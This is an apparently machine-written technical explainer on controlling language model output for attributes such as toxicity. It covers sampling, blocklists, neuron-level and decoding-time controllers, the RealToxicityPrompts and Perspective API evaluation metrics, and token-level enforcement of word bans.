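# Word blocklists and learned controllers for steering language model text toward chosen attributes

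## Where a controller can act on a language model's text

A language model estimates which word is likely to come next given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. A controller is any mechanism that intervenes in this process so that the finished text has, or lacks, a chosen property, called an attribute. Common attributes are toxicity (rude, hateful or threatening language), sentiment, topic and style. Controllers can be used for injection, which makes an attribute appear (such as cheerfulness in a shop's chatbot), or for removal, which makes one disappear (such as slurs in a newspaper's machine-written summaries).

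Researchers call the field controllable text generation. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) define the task as drawing a text X from P(X | C), the probability of X given a condition C, while keeping the text fluent, helpful and varied. Most of the difficulty lies in maintaining this quality. A model can avoid toxicity by writing nothing, and one of the paper's examples, "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", stays on topic but isn't usable English.

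Three kinds of controller act while the model is writing. A word filter sets the probability of every word on a blocklist to zero, so the model cannot write it. A decoding-time controller uses a separately trained model to raise or lower the probability of each candidate word at every step. A neuron-level controller raises, lowers or fixes the activations of selected units inside the network, before the model computes word probabilities.

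### From a prompt to the next token

The unit a model predicts is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model behind much of the early research on controllers, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits u into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(u(w) / T) / Σ exp(u(v) / T), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary.

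T is the temperature, and at T = 1 it has no effect. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. At T = 1, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its weight by e, about 2.7, and the division then makes the probabilities sum to one. The model draws a token at random according to these probabilities (this is sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Every later step takes the chosen token as input, so a change at one step carries forward.

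In an invented example, the prompt is "The referee was a total", and only five continuations have any probability. The second column gives the model's own distribution, and the others show how common sampling settings change it.

| Next word | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bastard | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| idiot | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
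| disgrace | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| professional | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| surprise | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Here the first three words total only 0.75, so the set also includes "professional".

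Samplers truncate the vocabulary because it has a long tail of improbable tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, traced the incoherence of plain sampling from GPT-2 to tens of thousands of these tokens, which are individually rare but together are sampled too often. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, avoids the tail but tends to produce repetitive and predictable text, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Tokens*, their survey of decoding methods. Most current systems fall between plain sampling and greedy decoding. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, puts typical default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, with truncation also available.

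These sampling settings change the text's attributes even without a controller. In the model's own distribution, the three insults ("bastard", "idiot" and "disgrace") have a combined probability of 0.75. Top-p raises that to 0.83, temperature 0.5 to 0.86, and top-k to 1. So a comparison of two controllers under different sampling settings partly measures the effect of the settings.

The order of these steps also matters. If top-k with k = 3 comes first, only insults remain, and no later reweighting can produce "professional". Similarly, if temperature is first set to 0.5, the three most likely words have a combined probability of 0.86, so a top-p cut at 0.8 removes "professional" too. La Rosa notes that top-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature because rescaling the logits does not change their ranking.

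### Attributes carried by words and attributes carried by meaning

Profanity depends on particular words. "Bastard" is profane in nearly any sentence, and a model that cannot write the profane words cannot write profanity, except by altering their spelling. But the threat "I know which bus your daughter takes" contains no word that anyone would put on a blocklist. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a decoding-time controller, gives the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed...", where the risky next word is "her". A blocklist cannot reasonably include "her", so whatever prevents the violent continuation has to take the context into account.

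Liang and colleagues make a related distinction between content control, which governs a text's vocabulary and structure, and attribute control, which governs abstract qualities such as sentiment. They class prohibiting specific terms as content control. A blocklist against toxicity therefore uses content control to control an attribute, and it can work only to the extent that toxicity coincides with the use of particular words.

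Toxicity can come from single words or from how words combine. Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. That covers both "bastard" and a politely worded insult. In the referee example, few lists of swearwords would include "disgrace", but the finished sentence is still abusive. Most experiments on controllers concern toxicity, and their results may not carry over to attributes that depend more or less on word combinations. Sentiment, for example, depends heavily on them, since "not good" is negative but contains a positive word.

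### What it means to dampen a neuron

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, computes its logits from a running sum. Each token of the text enters as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The two kinds of component that add to it are attention, which moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one, and feed-forward layers, which work on one token position at a time. After the last layer, the model computes each vocabulary token's logit as the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector for that token.

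A feed-forward layer is a collection of neurons. In GPT-2, each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own fixed input vector and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The outcome is one number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a second fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by that activation. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call this second vector the value vector and write the whole layer as

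FFN(x) = Σ m(i) · v(i),

where m(i) is the activation of neuron i and v(i) its value vector. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or about 36,000 value vectors. Newer models compute the activation somewhat differently, but the definition carries over: for Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, who work with Llama 3.1, a neuron is one hidden activation just before the layer projects back into the stream.

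Logits are dot products with the stream, so each value vector has a fixed positive or negative score for every token. Geva and colleagues found "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers" among the top-scoring tokens for one GPT-2 neuron. The neuron's activation at a given moment scales those scores.

Dampening a neuron means multiplying its activation by a number below one before its output is added to the residual stream. Multiplying by zero switches the neuron off. Raising a neuron means multiplying its activation by a number above one, and fixing it means holding its activation constant regardless of the input.

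Suppose a neuron in the last layer has an activation of 2 on the referee prompt, and its value vector has a score of 0.5 for "bastard", 0.5 for "idiot" and 0 for the other three words. The neuron adds 1.0 to the logits of both insults, so switching it off divides their weights by 2.7. After rescaling, the probability of "bastard" falls from 0.30 to 0.17 and that of "idiot" from 0.25 to 0.14, while "disgrace" rises from 0.20 to 0.31 and becomes the most likely word. Halving the activation instead lowers "bastard" only to 0.23. Changing one neuron makes two related words less likely without anyone having to name them, but part of the freed probability goes to a third insult.

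The arithmetic above leaves out a normalisation step that most models apply to the stream. A neuron in an early layer also changes the input to every later layer, so its value vector alone does not predict its full effect. Because all outputs are added together, it is hard to trace a behaviour to one neuron, as *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) also points out. Activation steering, a close relative of neuron-level control, avoids the need to find single neurons. It adds a vector to the model's internal activations, or applies a learned map to them, which shifts many activations at once.

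### What each family needs

The point at which a controller acts decides who can use it.

| Method | Acts on | Access needed | What someone must train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | next-token probabilities | logits, or a service that accepts changes to them | nothing; someone writes the list |
| Decoding-time controller | next-token probabilities | logits, for as many tokens as possible | a second model or a classifier, on labelled text |
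| Neuron-level controller | activations | weights and activations | no weights; labelled text serves to find the neurons |
| Prompting | the input | output text | nothing |
| Fine-tuning | the weights | weights, or a provider's training service | the model itself, or a small add-on to it |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can use every row. Customers of a closed service have far fewer options. Some services return only text, which customers can check against a list only after the model has written it. They cannot recover the missing probabilities by asking the model for them, because, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out, nothing guarantees that the figures a model writes down match the probabilities it computes.

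Partial access used to be enough for some learned controllers. In 2021 OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned log probabilities for the 100 likeliest tokens at each step, and Liu and colleagues ran their controller on those 100. Such access is now scarcer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, 164 of the 710 model endpoints that responded (23%) returned log probabilities, usually for between 5 and 20 tokens. Access to log probabilities is increasingly restricted on newer closed models, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Even a word filter depends on what the provider permits, and the supported parameters differ by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page. As a result, learned controllers mostly can't be used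 on the strongest closed models except by the companies that own them.

Activation steering needs comparatively little training data. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used 356 toxic and 379 non-toxic text samples to fit its activation-steering methods for reducing toxicity. A few methods belong to none of the three families. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) runs the model repeatedly, adjusting the vectors that represent the prompt in whichever direction lowers a toxicity score. The method trains nothing of its own, but the toxicity score comes from a trained classifier. It also needs access to the prompt vectors, which a text-only service does not expose.

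### Prompting, fine-tuning and the two kinds of model

The main alternatives to these are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting puts the request into the input. To inject a concept, Macocco and colleagues prepended lines such as "You are a chatbot that specializes in" followed by the concept's name. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on text that has the wanted attribute. This changes the model's weights, so no intervention is needed while it writes. The amount of text used varies widely. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 documents, whereas Macocco's team trained small add-on modules on 400 sentences per concept.

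How well prompting works depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to predict text. Given "The referee was a total", it continues the sentence, but given "Write politely about the referee", it may well add another writing exercise rather than following the instruction. Developers produce instruction-tuned models, such as chat assistants, by training a base model further to follow requests, often with additional safety training.

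Much of the research on controllers uses base models. Gehman's team and Liu's both worked mainly with GPT-2. Saglam and Kalogerias said in 2026 that they chose pretrained models because, without safety training, these are more likely to produce toxic text when a prompt provokes it, so a detoxification method has something to remove. This choice makes effects easier to measure, but many published results therefore describe models unlike the ones most people use. Macocco's team tested base and instruction-tuned versions of the same four models and found that activation steering was far less effective on the instruction-tuned ones.

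## Measuring control and fluency

Comparing controllers requires measuring at least control strength, which is how far a controller moves the attribute, and fluency, which is how natural the resulting text reads. A controller can easily do well on either one if it sacrifices the other. Most published figures for control strength come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and one classifier, Perspective API, so the quirks of both affect much of the evidence on controllers.

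### The RealToxicityPrompts test

Gehman and colleagues built the dataset from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored sentences from these pages with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 1, then drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of that scale. They sampled evenly because toxic sentences are rare online, and a random sample would have contained few of them. They then cut each sentence in half and kept the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 99,442 prompts in the released version.

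The bands are based on the scores of whole sentences. Half the sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did, because the toxic part was often in the half of the sentence left out of the prompt.

Gehman's team tested each model by having it continue every prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens per continuation, top-p sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 1. They summarised the toxicity scores with two metrics. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged across prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. Uncontrolled GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic prompts.

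Perspective scores each continuation without its prompt, so it misses some harm that depends on context. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed...", the words "her arm and wouldn't let go" describe an assault, but on their own they look fairly harmless.

The dataset marks 1,225 prompts as "challenging" because every uncontrolled model in the study (GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, and a model called CTRL in two modes) produced at least one continuation for each that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves, while the innocuous ones tend to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase such as "full of". The subset is useful as a quick stress test, but scores on it can't be compared with scores on the whole dataset. It also reflects the weaknesses of models from 2018 to 2020.

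### Why the number of continuations matters

Both metrics look at the worst of several attempts, so they rise with the number of attempts. If each continuation is toxic with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k continuations is toxic is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Chance that one continuation is toxic | At least one in 5 | At least one in 10 | At least one in 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
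| 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 72% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 93% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99% |

If 5% of continuations are toxic, 72% of sets of 25 contain at least one toxic one, but only 40% of sets of 10 do. A controller that cut the rate from 5% to 2% would also score 40% on sets of 25, so a controller with no effect would look just as good if it were tested on sets of 10.

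PPLM, a controller that uses a classifier's gradients to adjust the model's activations, took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2. Gehman's team therefore drew only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM, compared with 25 for GPT-2. On non-toxic prompts, they reported a toxicity probability (the chance of at least one toxic continuation) of 0.17 for PPLM and 0.48 for GPT-2. With 10 continuations, GPT-2's figure would have been between 0.23 (if every prompt carried the same risk) and 0.48 (if some prompts always led to toxic text and the rest never did). The smaller sample could therefore explain anywhere from none to most of the gap. Liu and colleagues later drew 25 continuations with PPLM, using a larger GPT-2 and a retrained classifier, and got 0.518, against 0.520 for the uncontrolled model.

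Expected maximum toxicity has the same weakness. When GPT-2 wrote without any prompt, Gehman's team estimated 0.44 for 25 continuations and 0.65 for 100.

Toxicity probability also saturates. If the share of toxic continuations drops from 20% to 10%, the toxicity probability for 25 continuations only falls from over 99% to 93%. The toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that the classifier labels toxic, would fall by half, and its expected value doesn't depend on k. HELM, a benchmark of language models from Stanford, uses the toxic fraction as its main toxicity metric. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that HELM draws 5 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. The worst-case metrics still suit someone who runs a public chatbot, for whom one slur in 25 replies is a serious failure.

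Taking the worst of 25 also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless continuations, the formula above gives a toxicity probability of 40% for a model that never writes anything toxic.

### Perspective API and its replacements

Perspective comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that has offered it free since 2017. It scores a short text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as threat, insult and profanity. Gehman's team treated the toxicity score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the tool, rejects that interpretation. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, a very different mix from real text. According to the review, the usual cut-off of 0.5 is a convention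 and doesn't mark the point where half of readers would object.

There is little evidence that Perspective's scores match human judgments of machine-written text. Three of Gehman's team labelled 100 GPT-2 continuations, and their labels matched Perspective's on 80% of them, with a correlation of 0.65. On 100 web documents, the figures were 88% and 0.83. The classifier therefore did worse on the kind of text that controller experiments produce, and the check covers only one model, from 2019. Its errors are also systematic, since it tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English.

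Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change, so the same text received different scores at different times. When Pozzobon's team rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, and the top band had shrunk from 25,000 sentences to about 5,000. Rescoring HELM's stored outputs moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method, fell from 0.332 to 0.236 within months of publication. Other methods' scores shifted by different amounts, so no single adjustment can correct the old scores. A paper that compares a new score for its own method with a rival's published score will probably favor its own method.

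As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and is not offering direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Those scores will remain available for comparison with past work, but nobody will be able to score new continuations with Perspective from January.

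Users can keep their own copy of an open-weight classifier, so it won't be retrained without their knowledge. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) looked for an open-weight classifier that matches Perspective. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. A classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model, reached 0.66, while six others scored between 0.01 and 0.47. Those six labelled between 6% and 88% of the text toxic, compared with 56% for Perspective and 41% for the RoBERTa classifier. Some of the six target only hate speech, which may explain part of the spread. Even so, a toxicity figure means little unless the reader knows which classifier produced it.

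The RoBERTa classifier was trained on public datasets from Jigsaw, which also built Perspective, so its agreement with Perspective partly reflects their shared origin. The same goes for Detoxify, which Hartmann's team describe as the most used open alternative. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI may change the model behind it, so scores from different dates may not be comparable. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open-weight models, accept a written definition of what to flag. That suits a company with its own content policy, but studies that use different definitions will not measure the same thing.

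Shared origins matter most when the classifier that grades a controller also helped build it, because the controller can then score well by reproducing the classifier's judgments, including its mistakes. For one baseline, Liu's team fine-tuned GPT-2 on the documents that Perspective had rated least toxic, then used Perspective to grade the output. The team trained its own controller on comments labeled by humans, but those comments came from a competition run by Jigsaw, which helped develop Perspective.

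For other attributes, researchers replace the toxicity classifier with a suitable one. Liu's team measured sentiment as the share of each prompt's 25 continuations that a sentiment classifier labeled positive, averaged over prompts. Because this measure is an average, drawing more continuations doesn't inflate it. The team grouped prompts by how positive GPT-2's continuations were without a controller. Neutral prompts started at 50% positive, so a controller could shift them in either direction.

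### Two uses of perplexity

Perplexity is the usual measure of fluency. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(x(i) | x(1), …, x(i−1))),

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token that actually comes next. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Papers on controllers use this formula for two quite different tests.

| Test | Whose probabilities | Which text | Main blind spot |
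|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-text perplexity | the controlled model's | neutral text by human writers | anything wrong with the model's own output |
| Outside-model perplexity | a separate, uncontrolled model's | the controlled model's output | repetition, which looks predictable and so scores well |

Fixed-text perplexity shows whether a controller has damaged the model's general ability to predict language. On held-out web text, Gehman's team measured a perplexity of 18.04 for GPT-2 and 19.00 for the same model with a controller that boosts non-toxic tokens. They concluded that the fall in toxicity hadn't come from weakening the model. But in this test the model always predicts the next token of someone else's text, so the test can't detect whether the model would get stuck in a loop after generating ten words of its own.

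Suau and colleagues tested a neuron-level controller on seven models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. It rose by less than 1 point in five models and by 2 in another, and it fell slightly in the seventh. Human raters compared continuations with and without the controller, and on average they found the controlled text less coherent in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. Ranking the models by their rise in perplexity gives nearly the same order as ranking them by lost coherence, but the rises were misleadingly small. In Mistral-7B, perplexity rose only from 6.24 to 6.96, yet raters found the original text more coherent in 39% of cases and the controlled text more coherent in 10%. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since half the prompts were toxic and a polite continuation of a rude sentence can seem out of place.

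Perplexity on a fixed text is close to useless for evaluating word filters. A single blocked word in the text makes the perplexity infinite. If the text contains no blocked words, the filter can only lower the perplexity, because it redistributes the blocked words' probability to the rest of the vocabulary.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) raise a more theoretical objection in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They proved that if a transformer of a common type copies some arbitrarily long string of zeros and ones with complete confidence, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero, because the few wrong tokens add almost nothing to the average. They also showed that perplexity mixes accuracy with confidence. Suppose a model choosing between two options is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer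 a probability of 0.99. Its perplexity is 2.5. A model that is right only 70% of the time, but gives its answers a probability of 0.7, gets a better (lower) score of 1.8. This matters for perplexity on fixed text, because a controller may change how confident a model is without changing what it gets right. It doesn't directly apply to scoring the fluency of generated text.

Outside-model perplexity is measured on the text that the controlled model wrote. Liu's team used GPT-2 XL to score continuations from the smaller GPT-2 Large. Their controller raised the perplexity from 25.45 to 32.41, but human raters, who compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts, found the two equally fluent. A controller is meant to move text away from what an uncontrolled model would write, and that shift alone can raise perplexity.

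Macocco and colleagues give five sample texts with their perplexity according to OLMo2-13B, an open model:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences on carrots as a source of beta-carotene | 5.15 |
| A sentence on London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| A fairy-tale opening about a rabbit who dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
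| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The worst text has the best perplexity score. The carrot question is good English, but it is short and puts a word in an unusual place, and both raise perplexity. Sampling settings also affect the score, since a lower temperature makes text more predictable whatever the controller does.

### Checking the metrics against readers

Macocco's team also tested the metrics. They used a language-model judge as the reference, a large model that rates text according to written instructions. The judge, an instruction-tuned OLMo2-32B, scored each continuation 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the prompt, and for the presence of the wanted concept or the absence of toxicity. Its scores agreed better with human ratings when it was asked for the score before the explanation, which also cut its output from about 150 tokens to 10.

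To check the judge, the researchers rated 1,200 continuations from the concept-injection experiments and 200 from the toxicity experiments, without knowing which method had produced them. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement.

| What the judge rated | Kappa with human raters |
|---|---|
| Absence of toxicity | 0.86 |
| Presence of the concept | 0.78 |
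| Fluency | 0.62 |
| Following the prompt | 0.46 |

The human raters' average agreement with one another was 0.82 on 30 shared examples, so the judge is about as good as another person on toxicity and clearly worse on fluency. Its large errors on fluency were rare, and it was two points off in only 15 of 1,188 cases. The figure for following the prompt is low because the judge gave full marks to some answers that people thought missed the point. In these answers, models asked to "explain a belief" defined the word "belief" instead.

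The team then compared metrics that take little compute with the judge, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation with judged fluency was 0 for outside-model perplexity and 0.81 for the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total. For control strength, the share of continuations that the RoBERTa classifier labeled non-toxic had a correlation of 0.96 with the judge's toxicity ratings.

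Repetition explains most of the contrast. One steered model, told to write about carrots, kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". The sentence has 6 different words out of 10, a ratio of 0.6. Over ten copies the ratio drops to 0.06, and perplexity also keeps falling because each repeat is easier to predict. Fine-tuned models, by contrast, often wrote ornate prose that was fluent but hard to predict.

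The correlation of 0.81 was calculated from 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method, so it doesn't show that the ratio can rank individual texts. All 48 come from concept injection, where the typical failure is to repeat the concept, so the correlation may not hold for detoxification, which has no target word to repeat. The judge's instructions also gave "repetitive" as an example of text that deserves a 0, which favours any metric that detects repetition. Macocco's team doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for future controllers with subtler side effects.

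The type-token ratio also has simple limitations. "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", the ungrammatical example from the survey by Liang and colleagues, has a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio falls as any text gets longer, because words like "the" recur, so it can only be used to compare texts of equal length. It also doesn't detect repeated phrases made of varied words. Liu's team counted distinct single words and distinct three-word sequences across the 25 continuations of each prompt. For one version of their controller, the single-word figure was 0.58, the same as for GPT-2, but the three-word figure was 0.73, compared with 0.85 for GPT-2.

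Broken text can also score well on measures of control. Macocco's team scored the presence of a concept by how similar a separate model's representation of the text was to its representation of the concept's name. Text that repeated "carrots are carrot" scored 0.60, higher than the 0.54 for sensible sentences about beta-carotene.

### A minimum protocol

A small team can carry out the following steps. They are written for toxicity, so any other attribute needs its own classifier and a new check against human labels.

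1. Use the same prompts, sampling settings, maximum length and number of continuations for every controller and for the uncontrolled model. Twenty-five continuations of 20 tokens match most earlier work. Add longer ones if the finished product will write longer text.
2. Use at least 1,000 prompts. The margin of error on a toxicity probability near 50% is then about 3 percentage points either way, against 10 with 100 prompts. Calculate it across prompts, because 25 continuations of one prompt are not 25 independent tests.
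3. Report the toxic fraction next to the two worst-case metrics, and keep toxic and non-toxic prompts apart.
4. Score everything in one session with an open classifier that played no part in building any of the controllers. State its version and cut-off. Rescore older methods' text instead of copying their published numbers.
5. Have people label about 200 continuations without knowing which controller produced them, and include some that the classifier passed as harmless.
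6. For fluency, have people or a judge model compare the outputs, and check the judge against the human labels. Add the type-token ratio and a count of repeated phrases, both at equal length. Treat perplexity as a warning sign only, and say which model scored which text.
7. Test several strength settings and plot control against fluency. Almost any controller can win on one of the two at a single well-chosen setting.

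## Building a word blocklist and enforcing it during generation

Building a word filter takes four steps: choosing a list, adding variants of each entry, converting the entries to tokens, and blocking those tokens during generation. The last two are the hardest because a list of words has to be applied to a model that generates tokens.

### From words to tokens

The usual starting point is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", which is public on GitHub. Gehman and colleagues used it for the word filter in their comparison of controllers, and the filter lowered GPT-2's toxicity only slightly.

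A list can also be built by measuring which words a model overuses. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove the stock words and phrases that readers call "slop" from machine-written fiction. They had each model answer 2,000 creative-writing prompts, then divided the frequency of every word and short phrase by its frequency in human writing. In Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, the name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in human text. The list for that model has 1,000 words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases. This method would miss a slur that the model uses about as often as people do.

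Each entry then needs its variants. Tokenizers like GPT-2's usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so "bastard" is tokenized differently at the start of a line than in mid-sentence. Capitalisation and plural endings also change the tokens. One word therefore needs 12 entries to cover the singular and plural in three capitalisations, each with and without a leading space. Omitting the forms with a space is the worst mistake, since nearly every occurrence in running text has one. Even a careful list misses some variants. Paech and colleagues cite a machine translation benchmark in which models got past bans by producing slightly altered spellings or closely related word forms.

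At each step, Gehman's filter takes every token that would complete a banned word and sets its logit to minus infinity, so softmax gives it a probability of zero. For a banned word made of tokens t(1), …, t(n), the filter compares the last n − 1 tokens of the text with t(1), …, t(n−1). If they match, it blocks t(n). A one-token word has no earlier tokens to match, so the filter blocks that token at every step.

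Paech's team give the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer might split into "cat" and "atonic". Gehman's rule blocks "atonic" only directly after "cat", so the model can still write "cat". A cruder method bans the first token everywhere, which removes the word "cat" and every other word that the tokenizer starts with the "cat" token. A common word such as "category" may have its own token and survive, but you have to run the tokenizer to find out.

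Gehman's rule has problems too. When the filter blocks "atonic" to prevent "catatonic", the text already contains "cat", so the model must finish the word some other way or leave a stray "cat" in the sentence. The rule also covers only one way of splitting a word into tokens, so the model could still write "catatonic" as "cat", "at" and "onic". When the banned word is a single token, the rule amounts to a first-token ban, so a filter against "cat" would also block "cation" if the tokenizer splits it into "cat" and "ion".

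Comparing text instead of tokens solves the last two problems. The *Antislop* software ignores capitalisation and reports a match only if no letter or similar character touches the banned string on either side, so a ban on "cat" doesn't match "cation". A filter that can only block upcoming tokens can't use this check, because it must act before the character after the word is generated.

### Where the blocked probability goes

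If a filter blocks words with a combined probability of b, softmax divides the probability of every other word by 1 − b. In the referee example ("The referee was a total"), this gives:

| Next word | No filter | "bastard" blocked | "bastard" and "idiot" blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| bastard | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| idiot | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0 |
| disgrace | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| professional | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
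| surprise | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Any of the three insults | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Blocking "bastard" raises the probability of "idiot" from 0.25 to 0.36, so the probability of some insult falls only from 0.75 to 0.64. The filter removes 0.30 of the probability on insults, but the two remaining insults gain about 0.19. Blocking "idiot" as well lowers the probability of an insult further, but "disgrace" is then the most likely word, and few people would want to ban it.

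Sampling settings can make this worse. If top-k with k = 3 runs before the ban, only insults are left, as in the earlier example, so the model must write one of the two that aren't banned. If the ban runs first, "professional" remains a candidate and the chance of an insult is 0.75. The ban should therefore run before any truncation. With greedy decoding the order makes no difference, because the model writes "idiot" either way.

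### Clean words and clean sentences

Even a perfect filter doesn't produce the text the model would have written if it had happened to avoid the listed words. In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) call token-by-token blocking "myopic" because it ignores how the sentence might continue.

A small example, loosely adapted from theirs, shows the difference. The text so far is "He's full". The model continues with "of" (probability 0.8) or "time" (0.2). After "of" it generates a swearword on the blocklist (0.9) or "himself" (0.1), and after "time" it always generates "now".

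| Sentence | Model | Word filter | Model, given a clean sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| He's full of [swearword] | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| He's full of himself | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| He's full time now | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The filter leaves "of" alone because the word is harmless, and then only "himself" remains. The result is an insult 80% of the time, ten times as often as the model would write that sentence by itself. Sampling from the model conditioned on a clean sentence keeps the original proportions among clean sentences, 0.08 to 0.20, and mostly avoids "of" in the first place. In symbols, the target is

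p(y | α) = p(y, α) / p(α),

where y is a whole sentence, α is the condition that it contains nothing on the list, and p(α) is the total probability of all clean sentences (0.28 in the example). Calculating p(α) exactly means adding up the probabilities of all clean sentences. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens to check.

A simple way to sample from the right distribution without that sum is to let the model write whole drafts and discard any that contain a listed word. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this is exact but can take a prohibitive number of drafts if the condition demands improbable tokens. It may be practical for a swearword list and short replies. If 5% of 20-token drafts contain a listed word, it takes an average of 1.05 drafts to get a clean one. Longer texts need more drafts. A 1,000-token text has 50 stretches of 20 tokens, and if each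 is clean with probability 0.95, independently of the rest, only 8% of drafts are clean and the average rises to 13.

Locally constrained resampling is an approximation that repairs drafts:

1. The model writes a draft as usual.
2. For each position, the method works out how probable every token in the vocabulary would be there if the rest of the draft stayed the same.
3. It treats the positions as independent of one another, which makes exact conditioning feasible, and draws a new sentence that satisfies the condition.
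4. It repeats this for several drafts, weights the new sentences to correct for the approximation, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.

If ỹ is the draft, y the new sentence, and p_ỹ the approximate distribution built around the draft, the weight is

w = p(y, α) · p_y(ỹ) / (p(ỹ) · p_ỹ(y | α)).

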